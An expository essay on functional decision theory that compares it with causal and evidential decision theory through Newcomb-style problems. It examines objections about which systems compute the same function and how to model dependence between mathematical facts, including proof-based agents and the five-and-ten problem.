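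The predictor in this problem responds to what the agent would do on seeing a full box. In some other versions, she responds to what the agent actually does. MacDermott and colleagues show that these versions create a cycle, because the act and the contents of the box depend on each other. With a perfect predictor, the equation for the box would be B := A. If the agent follows the rule "take one box if and only if the million is missing", no outcome satisfies both this equation and the agent's rule.

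The table compares the two versions for every rule that doesn't involve chance.

| Rule | Box, if a perfect predictor responds to the act | Average winnings, if a 99% accurate predictor responds to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always take one | full | $990,000 |
| Take one if full, both if empty | full or empty | $990,010 |
| Take both if full, one if empty | no consistent outcome | $10,010 |
| Always take both | empty | $11,000 |

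Allowing the predictor some errors doesn't repair the version with B := A. If everybody followed the contrary rule in the third row, it would be impossible for 99% of one-boxers to find a full box and 99% of two-boxers an empty one. MacDermott and colleagues mention one author who bans such rules. They instead make predictions depend on the decision rule, which in a mechanised graph means drawing the arrow from the rule. This removes the cycle, because the rule doesn't depend on what the agent sees.

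### Six theories

In 2009 Wei Dai proposed a decision theory in which agents do not update on what they observe, and such theories became known as updateless. MacDermott and colleagues combine this idea with three ways of evaluating options: conditioning, intervening in a physical causal model, and intervening in a logical one. Updateful theories evaluate acts given what the agent has observed. Updateless theories evaluate whole decision rules without it. This gives six theories:

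| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

(The paper's text at one point has CDT one-boxing, but this is a slip, since the surrounding argument is for two-boxing.)

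In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a theory's recommendation depends only on whether the theory is updateless. In the twin's dilemma, the twins observe nothing that could make updating matter, so the recommendation depends only on whether the theory uses physical interventions. FDT therefore combines two ideas, updatelessness and interventions on logical variables, and someone could accept either without the other. Like the original problem, the transparent version is poor evidence for logical variables, because updateless CDT also takes one box.

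MacDermott and colleagues conclude that, to be updateless, an agent has to choose between rules instead of acts and also stop conditioning on what she observes. If she compares rules but still conditions on the box being full, the rule of taking both boxes wins by $1,000, just as the act does. They treat FDT as choosing a whole rule, but in Yudkowsky and Soares's formula the agent chooses only the output for her present observation.

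Updateful FDT seems to have been new when MacDermott and colleagues described it. They expect it to disagree with EDT about XOR blackmail, but under their formula it appears to agree. The formula conditions on the letter, and if choosing the act also fixes the rule that the predictor examined, then paying implies a sound house, as it does under EDT. Updateless EDT looks more useful. They think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because it seems to differ only on questionable problems such as the smoking lesion, and an agent can apply it without knowing the effects of any logical intervention.

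### Giving up money in plain sight

Many people find it absurd to leave $1,000 in a transparent box. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more, although he grants that nearly all one-boxers leave with a million and most two-boxers with $1,000. The objection is stronger here than in the original problem, where the agent is uncertain what the opaque box contains. It also applies to large sums. With a 99% accurate driver, a rule of paying does better than a rule of refusing for any price up to about $989,900, so an FDT agent would pay $980,000 for the ride even after reaching town safely.

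Yudkowsky and Soares reply that CDT and EDT agents would themselves commit to taking one box if they had advance notice, which would raise their average winnings from $11,000 to $990,010. They argue that if it is rational to make such a commitment, it is also rational to behave predictably as if one had made it, which requires no foresight or resources. They add that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is in the box, and that a theory of rationality should not make people worse off for learning something.

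Some causal theorists, including Joyce, accept that it can be rational to bind oneself to an act that would be irrational without the binding. As in the original problem, the agent gains by being committed before the driver decides, not by paying once she is in town. But if she can foresee in the desert that she will keep the money for this reason, the driver can usually detect this and will leave her there. Both sides can agree on all these figures and still disagree about whether she should use the ones that take her arrival as given.

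Intuitions about particular cases don't settle the matter either. Yudkowsky and Soares note that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both transparent boxes, although the two problems have essentially the same structure. They suggest this is because death in the desert is more vivid than an empty box, and because refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved your life. The second reason is a real difference between the problems that the equations leave out. A CDT hitchhiker also pays if she values keeping her word at more than $1,000.

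Acting as one would have committed to act can also mean accepting a large loss. In another example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret unless the agent sends her $1,000. Publication would cost her and the agent $1,000,000 each. She starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay once it is running. An FDT agent refuses, and since the blackmailer is a perfect predictor, she never starts the program. But if she is wrong 1% of the time, always refusing costs the agent $10,000 on average and always paying costs $990, so an FDT agent also pays. Refusing is better only if her error rate is below about one in a thousand.

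Forgetting downstream variables also does not reproduce every commitment an agent might wish she had made. Suppose a predictor asks her for $1,000 because a certain digit of π is odd. If the digit had been even, the predictor would have given her $1,000,000, but only if she is someone who pays when it is odd. Before working out the digit, she would have agreed to pay. But the digit is not downstream of her algorithm, so she is not instructed to forget it. In such cases the FDT agent that Hebbar describes refuses, unless she separately adopts a policy of honouring the commitments she would have made before doing the calculation.

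## Which systems count as computing the same function

FDT's advice depends on which acts and predictions F has arrows to. Yudkowsky and Soares draw arrows from F to two physical systems when both "are computing the same function". This criterion is easy to apply to two copies of one program, but most decision-makers aren't copies of each other. Soares and Levinstein allow that the twin in the prisoner's dilemma may run only "a close approximation" of the agent's algorithm. They admit that a full statement of FDT needs a notion of similarity between algorithms, and leave this to future work.

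### Program, algorithm and function

Suppose a machine adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n by starting at zero and adding each number in turn. For n = 100, it outputs 5050, and so do four other machines. The first runs an exact copy of the program. The second runs a translation of the program into another programming language, which goes through the same steps. The third multiplies n by n + 1 and halves the result, which always gives the same total. The fourth looks up the answer in a stored table that ends at 100, and outputs 0 for any larger n.

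| Compared with the original machine | Same program | Same algorithm | Same function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | yes | yes | yes |
| Translation | no | yes | yes |
| Multiplies and halves | no | no | yes |
| Stored table | no | no | no |

The program is the text of the instructions, the algorithm is the method, and the function is the complete pairing of inputs with outputs. A modeller who requires the same program draws arrows from F to the original machine and its copy, and gives the other machines variables of their own. The intervention do(F = 5051) then changes two screens. It changes three if she requires only the same algorithm, and four if only the same function.

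The choice of standard also affects the twin's dilemma. If the other prisoner's program is a translation of the agent's, the agent defects under the strictest standard and cooperates under the other two. If the other prisoner uses a different method that always reaches the same answers, the agent cooperates only under the most lenient standard.

Requiring the same program is too strict, because renaming a variable in one prisoner's file would then break the link without changing what either prisoner does. Yudkowsky and Soares can't intend this requirement, because they say their two calculators may differ in design.

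Requiring only that two systems pair inputs with outputs in the same way is too lenient. Suppose the other prisoner is a machine that can only cooperate, and the agent's reasoning would lead her to cooperate whatever she observed. The two then compute the same function, so F has an arrow to both. She calculates that if she defected, the machine would defect too, so she cooperates and gets $1,000,000, when she would have got $1,001,000 by defecting. Her reasoning is also circular, because it assumes that the two compute the same function, which is true only if she cooperates.

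Requiring systems to use the same algorithm avoids both problems, but computer scientists have no generally accepted test for whether two programs use the same algorithm. Adding the numbers from 1 up to 100 and adding them from 100 down to 1 might count as the same algorithm or as different ones, depending on how much detail an algorithm is taken to include.

### Sharing an input

Two copies of a program agree only if they receive the same input. Topper (2020) argues in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that a deterministic decision process gives the same output on the same problem at any place or time, provided that the input includes only what is relevant to the problem. If the process tells two identical agents to toss a coin, they share the decision to toss but not the result. Twins in rooms 3 and 4 have slightly different inputs. To ignore the room numbers,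 a twin has to know that her output doesn't depend on them. This is usually a safe assumption, but it means she already knows something about her own function.

The formula for FDT makes sharing a variable even harder, because it sets F[P, G, x], which two agents share only if they also have the same probabilities P and the same graph G. Taken literally, this means hardly any two people would share a variable. Yudkowsky and Soares's ten voters would have ten separate variables because each knows their own name and address, so none of them could cite a shared variable as a reason to vote.

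In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz reads FDT much more broadly. On his reading, an agent considering an act supposes that FDT recommends it, and therefore that every FDT agent in history who faced the same problem chose it. In his example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children, and he ends up with a much worse life than a CDT agent.

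A defender could answer that father and son have different beliefs, and so different variables. The son can then remain childless without supposing that his father did the same. But this answer relies on the literal reading, which also separates the voters. A defender who wants to link the voters but separate father and son would have to specify which differences in belief matter.

Schwarz also asks whether FDT's outputs on other problems may change when the agent supposes a different output on this one. If so, FDT could recommend an act because a different act has advantages in a different kind of problem. The answer depends partly on what counts as the same function. If F belongs to a pairing of inputs with outputs, one entry can change while the others stay fixed. If F belongs to a program, the program itself would have to be different to return another output here, and that difference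 might affect its outputs on other problems.

### Calculators with opposite signs

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that none of these standards gives a definite answer, because what a physical system computes depends on how people interpret it. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the first does not. For 6288 + 1048, the first shows 7336 and the second shows −7336. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so the two run different algorithms. If the minus sign marks positive numbers abroad, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there is no deeper fact about which interpretation is right. Whether a predictor's simulation runs the agent's algorithm would then also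 depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation, and so would FDT's advice.

One reader of MacAskill's post replied that the calculators are "clearly isomorphic", meaning that each is a relabelling of the other. If the agent's output is "two-box" and the simulation's is "deux boîtes", she can still ask what follows from both. The equations support this reply. Let D₁ and D₂ be the two displays:

```
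D₁ := F
D₂ := −F
```

A modeller who prefers the foreign convention could instead use H = −F as the shared variable, with D₁ := −H and D₂ := H. Setting F to 7337 has the same results as setting H to −7337, so the choice of convention doesn't matter. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem, relabelling the simulation's final states doesn't change which of them leads the predictor to put in the million.

MacAskill's more general point is harder to answer. Most accounts of physical computation match a system's physical states with the steps of a calculation, and there are many ways to do this. For example, a clock's second hand passes through sixty positions in a minute. If an agent's deliberation has sixty steps, a code book could pair each position with a step, and under that code book the clock has carried out her deliberation. A sensible restriction is that the code book must also work for inputs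 the system didn't receive. The clock fails this test because its hand would have moved the same way if the agent had faced a different problem.

A more complicated system might count as computing the same function. MacAskill imagines that some part of the US economy happens to have the same structure as FDT's algorithm. An agent who supposes that the algorithm has a different output would then also have to suppose a different economy, and that difference could easily outweigh everything at stake in her actual choice. Defenders of FDT can't dismiss this merely because the match is a coincidence, since they accept an arrow to the calculators of aliens who discovered arithmetic independently, but they can say that it is extremely unlikely.

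Abram Demski, a defender of FDT who commented on the draft, agrees that a successful account should not have this consequence, and calls it one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. Demski gives two reasons for not giving up. First, people may need facts about which computations are running anyway, for instance to judge whether an organism is suffering. This gives a reason to hope that such facts exist but doesn't establish them, and the right standard for suffering may not be right for choice. Second, many decision theorists already treat probabilities as subjective, so they could treat the links between computations as subjective too. Two FDT agents with the same evidence could then draw different arrows, one cooperating and the other defecting, and neither would be mistaken. Demski concedes that less indeterminacy would be better.

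### The direction of the arrow

Another objection is that physical systems do compute functions, but the functions don't explain what the systems do. An engineer who finds an unlabelled circuit tries some inputs, records the outputs and concludes that the circuit adds. If it had behaved differently, she would have concluded that it computes something else. On this view the function only describes the behaviour, so the arrow between them should run from A to F, not from F to A. Someone who designs a calculator does start from the function, but nobody designed human beings to a specification.

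Saying that the agent's brain implements a decision function, which determines what she does, assumes the claim in dispute. Reversing the arrow doesn't work either. If the arrows ran from A to F and from F to B, forcing one calculator to show 7337 would change the sum, and so change what the other calculator shows. In fact, the other screen would stay the same, and the first calculator would just stop adding correctly.

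A stronger objection for the critic is that there should be no arrow at all, only a classification of systems by their behaviour. This is convincing if the function is a pairing of inputs with outputs, because the circuit's output for 6288 + 1048 is then one of the facts that make it an adding circuit, and the function can't also explain that fact. The objection is less convincing if the two systems share a program. As with the distant calculators, an inspector can identify the program before anyone runs it on this input, and she needs F to represent her uncertainty about both displays.

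The arrow then represents only what she can infer, and Yudkowsky and Soares claim no more than this. In a footnote, they say that they are agnostic about what logical objects are, and that they posit one only because it makes the exposition simpler than saying that the decision-makers depend on each other.

### A prisoner who may not be a twin

An agent will often be unsure whether the other prisoner computes her function. Let J = 1 if the other prisoner does so, on the same input, and let q be the probability of this. Otherwise the other prisoner's act is K, which has nothing to do with F and is "cooperate" with probability p:

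```
A := F
B := F if J = 1, otherwise K
U := 1,000,000 × B + 1,000 × (1 − A)
```

The two outputs are worth:

```
E(U | do(F = 1)) = 1,000,000 × (q + (1 − q) × p)
E(U | do(F = 0)) = 1,000,000 × (1 − q) × p + 1,000
Difference       = 1,000,000 × q − 1,000
```

The terms with p cancel, so cooperating is better exactly when q exceeds 0.001, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. An agent who thinks there is a 0.002 probability that the other prisoner shares her function gains $1,000 on average by cooperating.

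This low threshold depends on the payoffs. Defecting gains her exactly $1,000 whatever the other prisoner does, which isn't true of most prisoner's dilemmas. If a prisoner who cooperated alone lost $500,000 instead of getting nothing, the threshold would still be 0.1% when an unrelated prisoner would certainly cooperate, but about 20% when p is one half and about 33% when an unrelated prisoner would certainly defect. The calculation also assumes that F affects neither J nor K, which would be false if an unrelated prisoner could guess the agent's choice.

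We can estimate q from how often the prisoners' choices match only if nothing except a shared function makes them match more often than chance. In that case, if p is one half, they match with probability q + (1 − q)/2. The threshold then corresponds to a match rate of 50.05%, the figure in Lewis's version of the dilemma, and a match rate of 99% would imply that q is 98%. But two prisoners whose common upbringing determines their choices can match 99% of the time when q is zero. Even two strangers who each cooperate 99% of the time, for unrelated reasons, will match in about 98% of cases.

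Experimenting doesn't solve the problem. Demski imagines a robot that plays the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly against an exact simulation of itself. Whenever the robot changes its move, the simulation does too. The robot may therefore find it easier to conclude that it controls the simulation than that the two run on separate computers. It would then cooperate, but Demski admits that arrows learned this way would be an "unprincipled accident".

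Similarity between programs is also a poor guide to whether they compute the same function. If someone copied the agent's program and added a final line that reverses the answer, the two programs would be nearly identical, but the copy would always do the opposite of what she does. She should then defect and collect $1,001,000. A "close approximation" of her algorithm must therefore be one that usually gives the same answer as hers in situations like this one, and does so because of the steps they share.

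The calculation also helps to assess another of MacAskill's objections, that FDT's advice changes too abruptly. In one case, a physical process, S, inclines people to take one box and also puts money in the opaque box. FDT treats S like the smoking lesion and recommends taking both boxes. In a second case, someone looks at S and fills the opaque box if S will make the agent a one-boxer. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to call this person a predictor and recommend taking one box. If the predictor is then made gradually less sophisticated, FDT must change its recommendation at some arbitrary point.

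Adding this person should make no difference under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because she examines S as a doctor might look for a lesion and computes nothing that the agent computes. But the objection also applies to a series of cases in which S itself gradually becomes more like a simulation of the agent. Demski replies that every theory of expected utility has sudden switches, since an agent chooses an act worth 1 over one worth 0.999, and a tiny change in those values can reverse the choice. Another commenter compares this to choosing between two hotels as the price of the more expensive one slowly falls.

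In these comparisons, however, the options are almost equally good when the switch happens. The same is true of FDT if the changes to S raise q gradually past 0.001. If sameness is all or nothing, a tiny change to S could take q from 0 to 1 and raise the advantage of one-boxing from −$1,000 to $999,000. An agent who is unsure where the boundary lies can use intermediate values of q, but MacAskill denies that there is a boundary.

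### Predictors that don't copy the agent

MacAskill points out that most ways of predicting a choice don't involve running the agent's algorithm. A predictor might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or know what the agent has done before. Or she might have painted the transparent box the agent's favourite colour, knowing the agent would find it hard to resist.

If the agent has faced the same problem before and her function hasn't changed, setting F also sets her earlier choices, and so affects the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares reason similarly about someone who dislikes exercise but would benefit greatly from a few dozen visits to the gym. If this week's decision doesn't differ in any relevant way from next week's, they should assume they will keep making the same choice, so they go. But an agent facing her hundredth Newcomb problem remembers the other ninety-nine,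 and whether her earlier choices share F depends on whether those memories count as a relevant difference.

A predictor that relies on the agent's nationality usually doesn't compute her decision function, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. MacAskill objects that the intuition for one-boxing never depended on how the predictor works, so FDT loses much of its motivation. Several of his readers answered that two-boxing is correct here, because an agent can't change her nationality by choosing. Demski similarly suggests distinguishing Newcomb problems in which the prediction depends on the agent's function from those in which it is only correlated with her act. This position is consistent, but it means that the predictor's 99% record isn't enough to justify one-boxing, because the agent also needs to know something about the predictor's method.

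In one intermediate case, Demski imagines that 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that this is connected with why the agent, one of those readers, takes two boxes. If she supposes that she takes one box, she may have to suppose that the other readers do too. If the predictor fills a Scot's box with a probability equal to the proportion of Scots who one-box, this raises her chance of getting $1,000,000 by ten percentage points, which is worth $100,000, and she should take one box. If the predictor goes by the majority, and only 30% of Scots one-box, the extra 10% doesn't produce a majority, and she should take both. The fairy tale is an ordinary common cause, like an upbringing. It justifies an arrow from F only if it left its readers with the same way of reaching a decision.

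A predictor who reasons about the agent is the most important case, because Yudkowsky and Soares say that theirs doesn't literally implement the agent's function. She has an accurate representation of it, which could be a mental model, a simulation or notes on scratch paper, and the agent in effect has a "twin" in her mind. This is a fair description of a detailed simulation, but a predictor could also prove in a few lines that FDT agents take one box, as readers of the paper do, without going through any agent's calculation. Her prediction depends on what the function returns, although she doesn't compute the function. She is like the machine that multiplies and halves, except that she may be able to answer only this one question. A definition that requires two systems to compute the same function is therefore too narrow to cover her. The modeller needs an arrow from the function's output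 to what can be proved about it, both of which are mathematical facts.

FDT-like theories have trouble with such predictors even in simplified formal models. Demski cites the Agent Simulates Predictor problem, in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor and can work out its prediction. The agent may then treat the prediction as a known fact and take both boxes. A predictor that can foresee this by general reasoning leaves the opaque box empty.

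## Where arrows between mathematical facts come from

In the shared-function model, F is a root, meaning that no other variable affects it, and its arrows lead only to physical events such as an act, a prediction or the number on a screen. A predictor who proves a theorem about the agent is harder to model, because the agent's output and the theorem are both mathematical facts, so the graph needs arrows between mathematical facts. An intervention can then change a mathematical fact that depends on others, and the modeller has to know which other facts would change and which would stay the same.

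### Roots and internal variables

A root is easy to set because it has no causes in the model that could conflict with the new value. The modeller must still decide which systems compute F, but after that she only needs the ordinary rules for structural equations. F is also useful for prediction. In a discussion under *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, a forum post by Gary Drescher from 2010, Yudkowsky imagines three unreliable calculators working on one sum. Two show 17 and one shows 18. Suppose that 17 and 18 are the only possible answers and equally likely beforehand, and that each calculator independently shows the wrong one 1% of the time:

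```
P(displays | F = 17) = 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.01
P(displays | F = 18) = 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99
```

The first figure is 99 times the second, so the answer is 17 with probability 99%. (Yudkowsky suspected that a more principled graph would leave it uncertain which mathematical fact each calculator depends on, since a faulty one may in effect be doing a different sum.)

Setting a variable is harder when it has mathematical causes. Let L be the last digit of 678 × 987, which is 6, and let Q be its parity, L mod 2. This is the remainder after dividing L by 2, so Q is 1 if L is odd and 0 if L is even.

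```
L := last digit of 678 × 987
Q := L mod 2
```

The intervention do(L = 7) correctly changes Q to 1. But do(Q = 1) replaces only the second equation, so L stays at 6, and the product is now an odd number that ends in an even digit.

This follows from the definition of an intervention, which never changes anything upstream. (*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) proposes a more general definition of causation partly because of this restriction.) The restriction is correct for a gas grill, because someone can turn down the flame and leave the gas on high. But nobody can make a number odd and leave its last digit as 6, because no such number exists.

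The constraints that Beckers and colleagues add to causal models reveal the contradiction. If Q = L mod 2 is a constraint, do(Q = 1) has no solution. The modeller can then disconnect L from its equation, which in their system is equivalent to trying every value L could take. L could then be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and nothing selects one of these values.

Logic doesn't determine the direction of an arrow between two mathematical facts. "If L is 7, then Q is 1" is equivalent to "if Q is not 1, then L is not 7", so a modeller can reason from either variable to the other. She can also infer a fire from smoke or smoke from a fire, but in that case she knows that changing the fire would change the smoke and not the other way round.

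Even in this small example, the direction is open to dispute. A product is even if either factor is even, so anyone who notices that 678 is even knows Q without working out L. She could write:

```
Q := 0 if 678 or 987 is even, otherwise 1
```

This equation is as true as the other one, but it doesn't contain L, so do(L = 7) now leaves Q at 0. An engineer can find out which pipe feeds a burner by closing valves, but no experiment could show whether a product is even because of its last digit or because of its factors.

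### A digit of π inside the predictor

Drescher asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky answered that D depends on C if supposing various outputs for C lets us infer new facts about the output of D. Drescher thought this definition might be a serious flaw in timeless decision theory, and illustrated his concern with a variant of the transparent boxes problem.

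An infallible predictor works out whether the agent would take one box on seeing the million. She also picks an enormous number i and computes whether the ith digit of π is zero. She puts in the million if exactly one of these is true. The agent can't compute the digit, so she gives it a 10% chance of being zero. Let F = 1 if she takes one box on seeing the million, and let Z = 1 if the digit is zero:

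```
B := 1 if F ≠ Z, otherwise 0
```

She sees the million, so she knows that F and Z differ. If she supposes that she takes one box, she can infer that the digit is not zero. If she supposes that she takes both, she can infer that it is zero. By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit therefore depends on her choice. She then expects the million to be there whatever she does, so she takes both boxes for $1,001,000.

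If the digit stays as it is when she sets F, and she takes both boxes whenever the opaque one would have been empty, the figures are very different:

```
E(U | do(F = 1)) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 900,100
E(U | do(F = 0)) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000
```

Yudkowsky agreed that this part of the theory was unfinished and saw two ways to complete it. One was to construct a full graph of mathematical facts, showing which facts make others true. The other, which he preferred, was to treat mathematical knowledge differently depending on whether it came from reasoning or from looking at the world. Looking at a box is the only way the agent knows that F and Z differ. She can therefore draw the box as a physical effect of both, so that setting F changes the box but not π.

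Drescher doubted that the distinction would hold. He asked whether someone who sees an automatic theorem prover print "true" on a screen has learned a theorem by reasoning or by observation. A predictor could also deduce from the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe that the box is full, and tell the agent so. The agent would then have, as a theorem, the same information she would get by opening her eyes. Drescher also asked what would keep the full graph from containing loops, and whether mathematical causation was coherent.

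Yudkowsky then suggested a rule that once a computation has physically affected something, whatever anyone learns from that effect counts as one of the physical consequences. He thought this also solved another problem. Suppose a reliable predictor tells the agent that she and another player, X, will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma. X may be a piece of paper with "defect" written on it, and the predictor may have simulated the agent and compared the two. In that case both players affect the predictor's report, but the agent has no influence on the paper. If she had instead compared the two programs and proved that they agree, without learning what either returns, she could treat X's choice as dependent on hers. Yudkowsky conceded that the rule looked "a bit ad-hoc".

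Some readers answered that the source of the information is irrelevant. They argued that if the two choices are certain to match, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are possible, so she should cooperate. Chris_Leong (2019) partly supports this view in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*. In Leong's example, a predictor knows that two people will both choose option A if she tells each of them either "the other will choose A" or "the other will choose the same as you". Someone who hears the first statement should treat the other person's choice as fixed, while someone who hears the second should treat it as dependent on her own. If the predictor gives the two people different statements, one of them draws an arrow that the other leaves out. The arrows therefore depend on what each person knows, and there is no single correct graph for both of them.

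### False premises about one's own act

Inference is especially dangerous when the premise concerns the reasoner's own choice. Yudkowsky discusses an example from Drescher in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*. An agent chooses among several acts, where act i is worth i. She evaluates act 7 and finds it is worth 7. Then she considers act 6 and reasons: "I always choose the best act, so if I chose act 6, it would have to be worth at least 7." The inference is sound, but act 6 is still worth only 6. Yudkowsky's remedy is surgery, which means that when the agent sets her output, she cuts it off from everything that produced it, including the fact that she maximises utility. She then can't infer anything about those causes from the output.

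An agent that reasons only by proof has no such protection. In the five-and-ten problem, a program can take $5 or $10. Let S be the sentence "if the program takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets nothing". Suppose the program has unlimited time to search for a proof of S, and takes the $5 if it finds one.

If there is a proof of S, the program takes the $5. The first half of S is then true. The second half is also true, because standard logic counts "if P, then R" as true whenever P is false. A proof of S would therefore guarantee that S is true. By Martin Löb's theorem, if a system such as Peano arithmetic (the standard axioms for whole numbers) can prove that a proof of some sentence would guarantee its truth, it can also prove the sentence itself. So there is a proof of S, and the program finds it and takes the $5. Every step of the proof is valid, even though it leads the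 program to conclude that the better option is worthless.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a proof-based version of updateless decision theory that avoids this problem because it needs no graph. The program goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that one of its available policies would lead to that outcome. It returns the first policy for which it finds such a proof.

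Soares and Fallenstein apply it to a researcher who has copied the program's source code. She can release a computer virus that will cost the program $150 million unless it pays her $100 million, but she releases the virus only if she is confident that the program will pay. The best outcome for the program is to lose nothing. It can prove that a policy of refusing leads to this outcome, because the researcher's copy would refuse too, and she would never release the virus. No such proof exists for a policy of paying, because she blackmails programs that pay. The program therefore refuses. Nobody had to specify where its copies were, because the search for proofs finds them.

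False premises cause trouble here too, but they make options look too good. Suppose the design evaluates another program's options, which are High, Med and Low with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and that this program is a single line that always returns Low. Peano arithmetic can prove that it never returns Med. "If it returns Med, the payoff is 3" is then provable, because anything follows from a contradiction. If the search reaches this proof first, it reports Med as the best option. (Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.)

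The same feature protects the program when it evaluates its own options. If it returned a policy because of a proof that it does not return that policy, Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. So if the axioms are sound, the program never acts on such a proof. Soares and Fallenstein credit this result to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen.

This protection has serious drawbacks. The program has to determine when no proof exists, which no computer can do in general. It can't handle chance, because it looks for proofs of definite outcomes. It can also lose to a weaker opponent. Suppose the program and a human each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each gets their own number in dollars if the total is at most 10. The human writes 9, expecting the program to predict this, and the program then does best by writing 1.

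Chris_Leong describes proof-based methods as tricks for acting as if one had forgotten something, and proposes forgetting it explicitly. An agent choosing between $5 and $10 who knows that she maximises money can only take the $10, so she has no other choice to compare it with. If she forgets this and remembers only that she takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise, then every value of p describes a consistent agent, and the agent with p = 0 does best.

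More generally, Leong replaces the agent's function with a similar one that has a different output, and makes the same replacement in every linked process. No step requires supposing something impossible. But Leong doesn't say what "similar" means. The modeller also has to know already which processes are linked, which is what she wanted to learn from the arrows.

### Reading arrows off uncertainty

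Statisticians often infer causal graphs from patterns of independence, and *Operationalizing FDT* applies this idea to mathematics. The method takes the probabilities that someone who doesn't yet know certain mathematical facts assigns to combinations of them, and produces a graph that implies the independences in those probabilities. In practice, Hebbar starts with an intuitive guess at the graph, checks it against the probabilities and revises it until they agree, but a full theory would have to work without the guess.

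The method works in the following case. Two unrelated programs each print a whole number after a long calculation, and each number is odd with probability 1/2. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the parities of the two numbers and Q₃ the parity of their product. Q₁ and Q₂ are independent, but they become dependent if the modeller learns that the product is even, because finding that one number is odd would then show that the other is even. Q₃ depends on each of them, because the chance of an odd product is 1/4 overall but 1/2 if either number is known to be odd. The simplest graph with this pattern is the one most people would draw, with arrows from Q₁ and Q₂ to Q₃.

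If Q₃ is instead the parity of the sum, the method fails. Any two of the three parities are independent, and any two determine the third. Three graphs fit equally well, including one in which the second program's result is an effect of the first program's result and the sum. The graphs would no longer fit equally well if each number were odd with probability 60%, because the sum would then be odd 40% of the time when the first number is odd and 60% of the time when it is even. But someone who knows nothing about either calculation will naturally assign probabilities of one half.

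With only two variables, such as L and Q, there may be no independence to use. Suppose the modeller considers all ten digits equally likely. Two graphs imply exactly her probabilities:

| | Arrow from L to Q | Arrow from Q to L |
|---|---|---|
| How the values arise | L is any digit; Q is its parity | Q is a coin toss; L is any digit of that parity |
| After do(Q = 1) | L is even half the time | L is odd |
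| After do(L = 7) | Q is 1 | Q is 0 half the time |

Hebbar calls this the biggest obstacle to the proposal, and hopes that real graphs contain so many variables that some pattern of dependence will reveal the direction of the arrows. Researchers can also use experiments to find the direction of physical causes, but in mathematics they have only the patterns of dependence.

The modeller must also reason from a state of mind in which she knows how L and Q are related but doesn't know their values. Once she knows that L is 6 and Q is 0, both facts have probability 1 and are independent of everything. Hebbar suggests restoring an earlier state of her mind or erasing particular arguments from it, but has no specific proposal for doing either. The resulting graph might depend on her education, since someone who learned to find parity from the factors may never have had the beliefs that link parity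 to the last digit.

A logical inductor would provide a more systematic record of earlier states. It is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them step by step, so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits against it while risking a limited amount. The modeller can try to infer a graph from the probabilities it returns for a given set of axioms and step number. To forget a fact, she uses the probabilities from an earlier step.

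She still has to choose a step at which the algorithm has learned that odd numbers end in odd digits but has not yet worked out the product. There may be no such step, particularly for a product as short as 678 × 987. The guarantees for logical inductors mostly concern the long run, so they provide little assurance that the probabilities at a particular early step are sensible.

### Counting shared steps of proof

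Another of Hebbar's proposals doesn't require ignorance. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols, K(X), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The algorithmic mutual information of two strings is the length one saves by printing them together:

```
K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y)
```

For two copies of the same book, this measure is about the complexity of one copy, and for two unrelated books it is close to zero. Hebbar applies the same idea to proofs. If two theorems each take 100 lines to prove, and 80 of those lines establish a result that both use, a joint proof takes 120 lines. The theorems count as dependent because proving them together saves 80 lines. People are usually confident of a mathematical claim long before they have a proof, so Hebbar would like to extend the measure to heuristic arguments, which make a claim plausible without proving it.

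The input is a set of facts, which may all be known, and the output is a number for each pair. The number is the same in either order, so it doesn't determine the direction of an arrow. To find the direction, the modeller would again need to look at three or more facts and see which become dependent given others. Hebbar also wants to check whether the resulting graphs match intuition.

Proving two facts together can't save more than the length of the shorter proof, so facts with short proofs always look nearly independent by this measure. For example, L is 6 because 8 × 7 = 56, and Q is 0 because 678 is even. Each proof takes about a line and they share almost nothing, even though anyone who knows L also knows Q.

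A commenter pointed out that the measure seems to capture only positive dependence, where one fact makes another more likely. Two facts are negatively dependent if they are less likely to be true together than if they were independent. But a proof of one theorem can never make another harder to prove, since one can ignore it, so a joint proof need never be longer than two separate ones, apart from a few symbols for joining them.

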